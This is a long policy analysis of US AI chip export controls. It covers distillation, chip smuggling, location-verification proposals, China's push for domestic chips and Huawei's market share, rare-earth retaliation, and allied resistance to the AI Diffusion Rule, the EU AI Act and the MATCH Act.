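In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves compute because the strong model's owner has already done the trial and error that produced good answers. DeepSeek showed this openly with its own models in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model. One of these small models reasoned better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

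American developers object when others collect their models' answers without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. The chip controls don't cover the text a model writes, so its complaint is mainly about fraud and broken terms of use.

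Distillation replaces only some of the compute a developer needs. If each of those exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. A developer therefore still needs a large cluster to train the basic model, and more chips to serve its users. Distillation reduces the compute needed for the final stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

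### Enforcement and location checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 for all export controls, while Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Enforcement has increased since. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also claimed that fines across all export-control cases, not just those involving chips, had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden years, though one or two very large settlements could account for most of that increase.

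Smuggling can be very profitable. In one case Epoch AI lists, a trader bought about $50 million of hardware and resold it for $103 million. A smuggler who expects a one-in-four chance of exposure, with a trial years later, may still find that profit attractive.

Members of both parties in Congress support the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that quick to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks also cause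 delays.

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building remote controls into chips would create weaknesses for hackers and damage trust in American technology. The bill's supporters reply that a chip can report its location without anyone being able to switch it off. The worry about trust has some basis, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing the American calls for location tracking. Location checks would also do nothing about chips already smuggled or chips that Chinese companies rent in permitted locations.

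At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require buyers outside the United States to run software that identifies where their servers are, which weakens the claim that such checks are impractical. It has also developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. A legal requirement would still help, because Nvidia can drop its own policy, and the Megaspeed shipments suggest that its internal rules haven't always worked.

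### Do the controls still bind?

The price of smuggled chips is some of the best evidence that the controls limit supply. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers wouldn't pay that if they could legally get all the chips they wanted. The premium also covers the smugglers' risk, so it doesn't measure the shortage exactly.

Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted countries had accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. By a rough calculation, if China had kept a fifth of the world market, it would have had about 4 million H100e by the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's figures, it had about 1.2 million from lawful imports and domestic production, a gap of 2.8 million. Smuggling would have filled about a quarter of the gap on the central estimate, a tenth on the low estimate and more than half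 on the high estimate. The controls did not cause the whole gap, because Beijing also limited purchases, and China might have lost market share anyway when American companies began spending so heavily. Counting rented chips would make China's shortage smaller.

The total amount of smuggled compute also doesn't show how the chips are distributed. It is about as much as xAI owned at the end of 2025, but xAI keeps its chips in a few very large data centres. Chinese sellers have described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and a developer can't easily train a frontier model on chips scattered among hundreds of owners. But the larger alleged schemes could have supplied whole data centres, and nobody has published a reliable account of where those chips ended up.

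Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, the controls seem to have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American rivals. The controls are much less effective at keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military, since C4ADS found institutes with defence ties buying such chips through ordinary procurement contracts.

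## Have US chip controls strengthened China's drive for self-reliance?

In the autumn of 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about three times the previous year's price for servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington had already agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved their import. Beijing wants Chinese developers to use Chinese chips and is willing to leave them short of compute to achieve this. People disagree about how much of this policy the American controls caused and whether the controls have made it easier or harder to carry out.

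### How a ban could help the industry it targets

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI compute market, according to Epoch AI. Chinese engineers had written their programs for CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's Ascend chips would have meant months of rewriting for a slower product. Huawei therefore lacked the large customers who find a chip's faults and pay for the next version. Those who think the controls backfired say that Washington gave Huawei those customers by taking away Nvidia's better chips.

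The controls may also have strengthened the case for domestic chips inside the Chinese government. Officials who wanted to favour domestic chips used to have to explain why companies should give up better imports. After 2022 they could answer that the United States might cut off the imports at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case most often. He says the controls forced an American company to cede China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia wants the sales, so he has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, has less at stake. Its *On the Shifting Global Compute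 Landscape* (2025) argues that scarce chips probably also pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models, which they then released freely. But the article claims only a correlation between the controls and China's chip production.

### Why the controls may have cost China more than they gave it

The opposing argument is that China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. Its national chip fund and its plan to replace imports were both several years old when the 2022 rule came in. If the state was going to push companies towards domestic chips anyway, the controls did little to cause that push. Their effect was to create a shortage of good chips and of the foreign machines and memory that Chinese factories need to make their own.

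CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real aim of the controls is to limit China's AI, so people misjudge them by looking at the chip industry. By that standard, the controls would still be working even if Huawei sold every chip it made, as long as the gap in computing power between the US and China kept growing.

The two sides are partly talking about different goods. A ban on finished chips protects Chinese chipmakers from a competitor, much as a tariff would, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for them to produce anything. Huang's argument is good against the first kind of ban but weak against the second. The United States could in principle sell China chips while withholding the machines and memory needed to make them, and until recently the Trump administration was doing roughly that.

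### State money and foreign machines

Central funding grew faster after 2022 than before. The state put about $21 billion into its chip fund in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 (204 billion yuan, though some accounts give $35 billion) and $47 billion in May 2024. Funding therefore rose by about $8 billion in the second round and $18 billion in the third. The rounds came five years apart, so a third was due around 2024 even without the controls, but the controls may have made it bigger. The central fund is only part of the spending. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes more than 30 cities developing AI data centres, with the central government encouraging local subsidies. Some of that money would have been spent even without the controls, because of worldwide enthusiasm for AI.

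Purchases of foreign machines rose sharply. China spent about $28 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chip that the controls did not cover, and buyers also had reason to stock up before the rules tightened again. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon, has since told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. In 2024 the share was over a third. The fall doesn't show that Chinese toolmakers have replaced ASML, because Chinese factories may have enough machines for now, or ASML's other customers may be growing faster.

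SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, was also making progress before the October 2022 rule. That summer it was already shipping chips made with a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC had reached in 2018. But the United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the progress before the 2022 rule also came under American pressure.

### Huawei's share of the market

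The clearest change is in sales. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the market research firm IDC.

| Company | AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
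| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |

The figures for the four smaller companies are calculated from their market shares. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 chips in the same months of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, and IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share a year earlier was about 64%. Combined shipments by all other companies nearly doubled, but the whole market grew by about 5%. Chinese companies badly needed compute in those months, so the slow growth suggests that supply was limiting their purchases.

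The shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power, so they can't be compared directly with Nvidia's earlier 90%. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Some of Huawei's growth also came from parts made abroad. By the estimates in the previous section, TSMC unknowingly made enough processor parts for about a million of Huawei's chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but by IDC's figures it shipped more than that in six months. The TSMC parts and a broader definition of an AI chip may explain the difference. To the extent that Huawei's rising share depended on the TSMC parts, it reflects successful evasion as well as self-reliance.

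### The shortage of memory

How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's depends on the precision of the numbers they process. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, as about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. Its rating is probably higher because the 950PR processes 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, while Nvidia's chips of that generation have no built-in support for 4-bit numbers. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference (running a finished model). Tom's Hardware considers Chinese chips serious competitors for inference now, but not yet for training.

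Huawei's own plans would leave its chips well behind Nvidia's. The company expects its 2029 chip, the Ascend 980, to perform 7.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, less than half the 17.5 quadrillion of the chip Nvidia is launching in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking thousands of them, which uses far more electricity.

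Producing enough chips is the bigger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main bottleneck. HBM consists of memory chips stacked so that a processor can reach a lot of data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate its production. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024.

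The research firm SemiAnalysis supports the idea that processors are not the tightest limit. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It thought 20,000 a month would be plenty for Huawei's AI chips. Its forecasts of Huawei's output already use a conservative estimate of yield, the share of chips that work. But production is slow. According to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC.

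Chinese chipmakers have turned to the grey market for memory, where they typically pay several times the price abroad. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for its forthcoming Ascend 950DT, up 20–50% from two months earlier. Huawei can pass the higher costs on to its customers because Nvidia is not a full competitor. The ban on finished chips therefore helps Huawei sell at high prices, although it can sell only a limited number because memory is banned too.

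The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours the controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's AI chip output at less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. If Huawei's output is anywhere near 4% of Nvidia's, a hundredfold increase would bring it to almost four times Nvidia's present output.

The gap also shows up in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

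### What happened when Washington loosened the rules

Washington has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip it had blocked, the H20 in 2025 and the much faster H200 in 2026. If Chinese companies were buying domestic chips only because they couldn't get American ones, they should have gone back to Nvidia when those sales were allowed.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | Questions Nvidia about security risks, discourages H20 purchases, then tells big companies to stop ordering another weakened Nvidia chip |
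| December 2025 and January 2026 | Announces H200 sales, then sets the terms for licences | Holds back import approval |
| July 2026 | Tells Congress that H200 exports have been trivial | Reportedly offers developers limited numbers for training |
| August 2026 | | Lets the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | Restricts rentals of advanced chips abroad | Still blocks large imports |

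Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the United States imposed the licence requirement to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, when the company could again apply for licences. The H20 was a weak chip by then, so some buyers may have lost interest.

The H200 is a better test because Chinese developers badly wanted it. In January, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, defended the new policy on exporting it as good for American technology. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the policy's terms, including independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. Yet *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July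 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong.

Beijing then allowed limited imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the total on offer may have been under 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

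The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people and deserves some doubt. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them must have arrived later. But in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported selling only $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, about a tenth of what a buyer in China had been paying for one in a server the year before. At a more realistic price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the two people may have been wrong. If they were right, Beijing was keeping out nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

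On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had resigned the week before, and although he returned within a fortnight, Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China. A Georgetown University researcher pointed out that China had largely refused the H200 before Nvidia stopped selling it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

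### Backlash, bargaining or industrial policy?

Beijing let some H200s in and let companies keep more of them abroad, which suggests that it did not refuse the others out of anger or distrust of American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also reportedly ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia chip, worth over $35 billion at list price, so they presumably did not expect the government to block everything from Nvidia.

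A bargaining government would be expected to reward concessions, but Washington's offer in December 2025 brought almost no purchases for eight months, despite a summit between Trump and Xi in May. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that he might allow those in two or three years. Bargaining may explain part of the delay, but no published evidence shows Beijing offering to take H200s in return for Blackwells.

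Industrial policy fits the details best. Officials let companies apply for American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weak, but reserved inference for domestic suppliers. One objection is that keeping the H200 out did not win Huawei many extra orders that year, because its Ascend 910C had sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). The officials must have been thinking further ahead. If companies could fill their data centres with Nvidia's chips in 2026, their engineers would keep writing for CUDA, and Huawei would struggle to win them over in 2028.

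American policy strengthened that reasoning. The United States had banned the H20, allowed it again, and then allowed the H200 under terms that many in Congress wanted to undo. A buyer that might lose its foreign supplier after the next US election has good reason to keep a domestic one in business, even at some cost. Beijing probably wanted to replace Nvidia anyway, but Washington's reversals made waiting look riskier.

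### Winners and losers inside China

The United States restricted rentals of chips abroad on 16 November 2026. The next day, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and by 6.8% respectively, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Judging by that day's trading, investors expected the rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt the companies that use chips, though they may turn out to be wrong.

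Huawei gained the most. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Smaller chipmakers gained too. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance, reaching 100,000 chips for the year. The ministries that approve imports also gained influence, because companies that want H200s now need their permission. Officials who worry most about national security probably found it easier to win arguments, though this is an inference from the policy, since their debates are secret.

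Chinese developers paid more for both smuggled and domestic chips, and they are now losing some of the compute they rented abroad. The think tank IFP had forecast that rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not a lack of money. Few executives say such things now, and companies waiting for import permits have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond when reporters asked about the chips in Hong Kong.

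Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, was more candid in September, when he said the company didn't "have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and would not expand much abroad. He was stressing demand, as a sales pitch normally would, but he was also admitting a production problem, which helps the case for keeping the controls.

Chinese officials condemn the controls as harmful and unjust. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Such complaints count against the view that the controls benefit China. Officials might complain about a policy they secretly welcomed to win sympathy or concessions, but Beijing has also used bargaining power to try to stop new controls.

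### Rare earths and the limits of retaliation

China's bargaining power comes largely from minerals. In December 2024 it responded to new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

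Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Foreign carmakers soon ran short, and some halted production. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal over magnets.

A second round began in September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls. Trump threatened a 100% tariff, but when he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year and China agreed to suspend the October controls. China suspended the mineral ban soon afterwards. This is the best evidence that retaliation changed American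 technology policy, because the United States agreed to suspend a specific export rule within weeks of China's response.

For about a year after that, the two governments kept a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and Beijing allowed mineral exports. Neither was fully satisfied. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

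The rule on foreign data centres strained the bargain three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, called Trump "Xi's best option" and thought new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce.

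Retaliation therefore won China a delay and some concessions, but not Nvidia's best chips or an end to the core controls of 2022. It may win less in future. After three summits in a year, Xi had influence over Trump, who could loosen rules made by his own officials. But by December, leaders in Congress had agreed to put three China chip measures into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would limit what Trump could offer.

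China's export controls have also pushed the US toward self-reliance. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Like the ministries in Beijing, the department decided to pay more for a supplier that a rival could not cut off. But new mines and magnet factories take years to build, so China will keep most of its leverage for some time.

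### A shortage now, a competitor later

The dispute over whether the controls backfired is partly about timing. The controls hurt China from the start by leaving its developers short of chips, but they will hurt the United States only later, if at all, when Chinese chipmakers have good products and customers who no longer need Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, with Chinese memory production still too small for it to catch up. Someone who thinks the most important advances in AI will come before then should be inclined to favour the controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades should worry more about the chip industry China will have by the end.

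The case for the controls also depends on what would have happened without them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in one year would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. By the estimates in the previous section, that is also more than all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. But the scenario assumes that Beijing would let the chips in. It reportedly offered to admit fewer than 200,000, so Beijing was already refusing most of the compute that Washington could have withheld in 2026.

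China's refusal of American chips also weakens the case for loosening the controls. Huang proposed selling China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on them. That might have worked in 2022, when Nvidia had 90% of the market and Huawei had few customers, but by 2026 the Chinese government could turn the offer down. Washington can still make China's chip shortage worse, but lifting the controls may no longer end the drive for self-reliance.

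## How do allies and companies resist AI rules imposed on them?

Allied governments and Western companies also resist AI rules they never agreed to, but mostly openly. They lobby the people who wrote the rule, decline to cooperate, or get their own government to threaten the other side. They have used all three tactics in disputes over an American rule that rationed AI chips worldwide, the European Union's AI Act, and the chip bills that Congress was finishing in December 2026.

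### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended American chip controls worldwide and divided countries into three tiers, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
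| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100e per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | None |

The second-tier allowance was about 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Small buyers could import up to about 1,700 H100 equivalents without using any of the allowance. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half their compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

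Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule had three aims: to concentrate the training of frontier models in the United States and trusted countries, to shut China out, and to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The third aim was bound to annoy countries that had done nothing wrong. CSIS argues that forbidding a country to try to lead in AI goes well beyond telling it that it was never going to succeed.

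Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the second tier, including Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy. The European Commission complained the day the rule came out that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which would have made it the third-largest data-centre country. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion there, probably more than the 7% limit allowed, and one of its executives attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. But there was a reason to worry about Malaysia, because the Chinese company ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts there.

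CSIS thought second-tier countries might develop modest AI industries independent of Washington, and doubted that they would rebel or turn to China. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but exempted published weights. CSIS expected this to push second-tier countries towards open models, which Chinese developers supply in large numbers. The rule did not last long enough to test either prediction.

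### The case for the rule, and its withdrawal

Some American companies wanted to keep the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the government to preserve and strengthen it, arguing that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic expected very powerful AI as early as 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, so it stood to lose much less from the rule than Nvidia did.

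As evidence that controls work, Anthropic cited an Epoch AI analysis of the compute used to train leading models. American developers had been increasing their training compute about fivefold each year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would grow 4.6-fold in three years. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first chip controls, so something else must have started it.

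The two sides disagreed partly about timing. CSIS accepted that losing the goodwill of second-tier countries might be justified if human-level AI were only two or three years away. If human-level AI takes much longer, those countries have time to find other suppliers, and the United States loses the influence the rule was meant to secure.

The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, three days before companies had to start complying. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), allies and American AI companies had strongly opposed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier.

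The objections may not have been decisive, since a new president could easily drop his predecessor's rule. But Trump kept most of Biden's controls on China, and a month earlier he had added the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20. The rule he dropped was one that hurt friendly countries, some of which had a lot to offer. He was in the Gulf that week to announce large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the rule's second tier.

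The Bureau also warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American law, because Huawei probably had them made in violation of export controls. Second-tier countries were therefore freer to buy American chips, but took a legal risk if they bought Chinese ones. Some of the relief was temporary, because the licence rules of November 2026 again covered Malaysia and several other former second-tier countries.

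### American developers and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. American developers had no vote on the Act, but they can avoid it by staying out of the European market. That makes it a milder imposition than a chip ban, though few developers want to give up so many customers.

Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that offers one way to meet these duties.

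Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta still had to obey the Act, but it could choose its own way to show compliance, though it would face more questions from the regulator. Because Meta refused openly, the Commission knew who objected and why, which it would not have known if Meta had signed the code and quietly ignored it.

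The American government took the companies' side. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That spring American diplomats wrote to the Commission to criticise the draft code. In August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers that looser digital rules could bring lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and the AI Act was a secondary target.

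### Who delayed the European rules?

The EU postponed part of its AI Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027. It also gave makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028.

Pressure for the delay came from Europeans as well as from Trump. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already asked for a pause, and France and Germany proposed a one-year delay that November. The European bodies writing the technical standards were also badly behind schedule, so companies would have had to obey the law before being told in detail how.

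The EU's choice of which duties to delay suggests that European pressure had more influence than American pressure. The delay covered the high-risk duties, which fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had begun on schedule in August 2025, even though these fall mainly on American developers and Meta and the American government had attacked them. If Washington had been dictating the result, it should have won more for its own companies.

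American pressure probably still contributed to the Commission's reversal. It ruled out a pause in July 2025 and then proposed one in November, after months of tariff threats. But in those months it also became clear that the standards would not be ready, so we can't tell how much the threats mattered.

### How Nvidia won in 2025 and lost ground in 2026

American companies have more influence in Washington than in Brussels. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first choice of advanced chips before Nvidia or its competitors could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Eastland reports that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him, though Banks is not a neutral source for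 that figure. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported the bill.

By autumn 2026, Nvidia was losing the argument in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to a New York Times report of 29 October about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Times, American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the allegation unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

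Lawful sales added to the anger. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now counts as a Chinese military company. None had been delivered by then.

Members of both parties had been working on the new bills for months before the scandal. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included all three by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The scandal made them much harder to remove. One of the three is the Chip Security Act, with its location checks. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and anything better, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad. Lau and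 colleagues describe the sales ban as permanent in a November draft, while Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put all three bills in the final defence bill. The White House had suggested some of the wording on remote access without endorsing the bills. Neither the House nor the Senate had yet passed the final defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the three bills' chances looked good.

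### What the MATCH Act demands of the Netherlands and Japan

The MATCH Act mainly targets the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Its supporters complain, with reason, that in October 2022 the United States made its own toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories, while foreign competitors had to withdraw only staff with American passports. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted many machines and spare parts, but as of early 2025 they still refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China.

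The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally refuses, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that ally's machines. The bill claims authority over foreign goods with any American content, and even over those containing a chip that was probably made with American technology. An ally that later adopts its own controls can have the American ones lifted. The bill also calls a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, the best and most lasting solution, but an ally negotiating under a 150-day deadline has little freedom to refuse.

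The Dutch government has fought the bill openly since the spring. Its trade minister told parliament that he had sent objections to Congress and the American government, according to the South China Morning Post. In June a Dutch minister complained in person to Lutnick and members of Congress. In November the foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ASML's finance chief argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese toolmakers develop their own machines faster.

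ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. Rhodium Group reports a better argument from toolmakers, that Chinese engineers trained on the foreign machines would take over the servicing and the toolmakers would no longer see what Chinese factories were doing. But even well-trained engineers would struggle without the manufacturer's support, and each month of foreign help lets the chipmaker SMIC improve its production.

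The campaign won one concession. Under the April text, companies needed a licence to service restricted machines, but officials had to refuse it, which amounted to a ban. Under the version that Scott approved, companies have some chance of getting one.

### Lobbying and cheating

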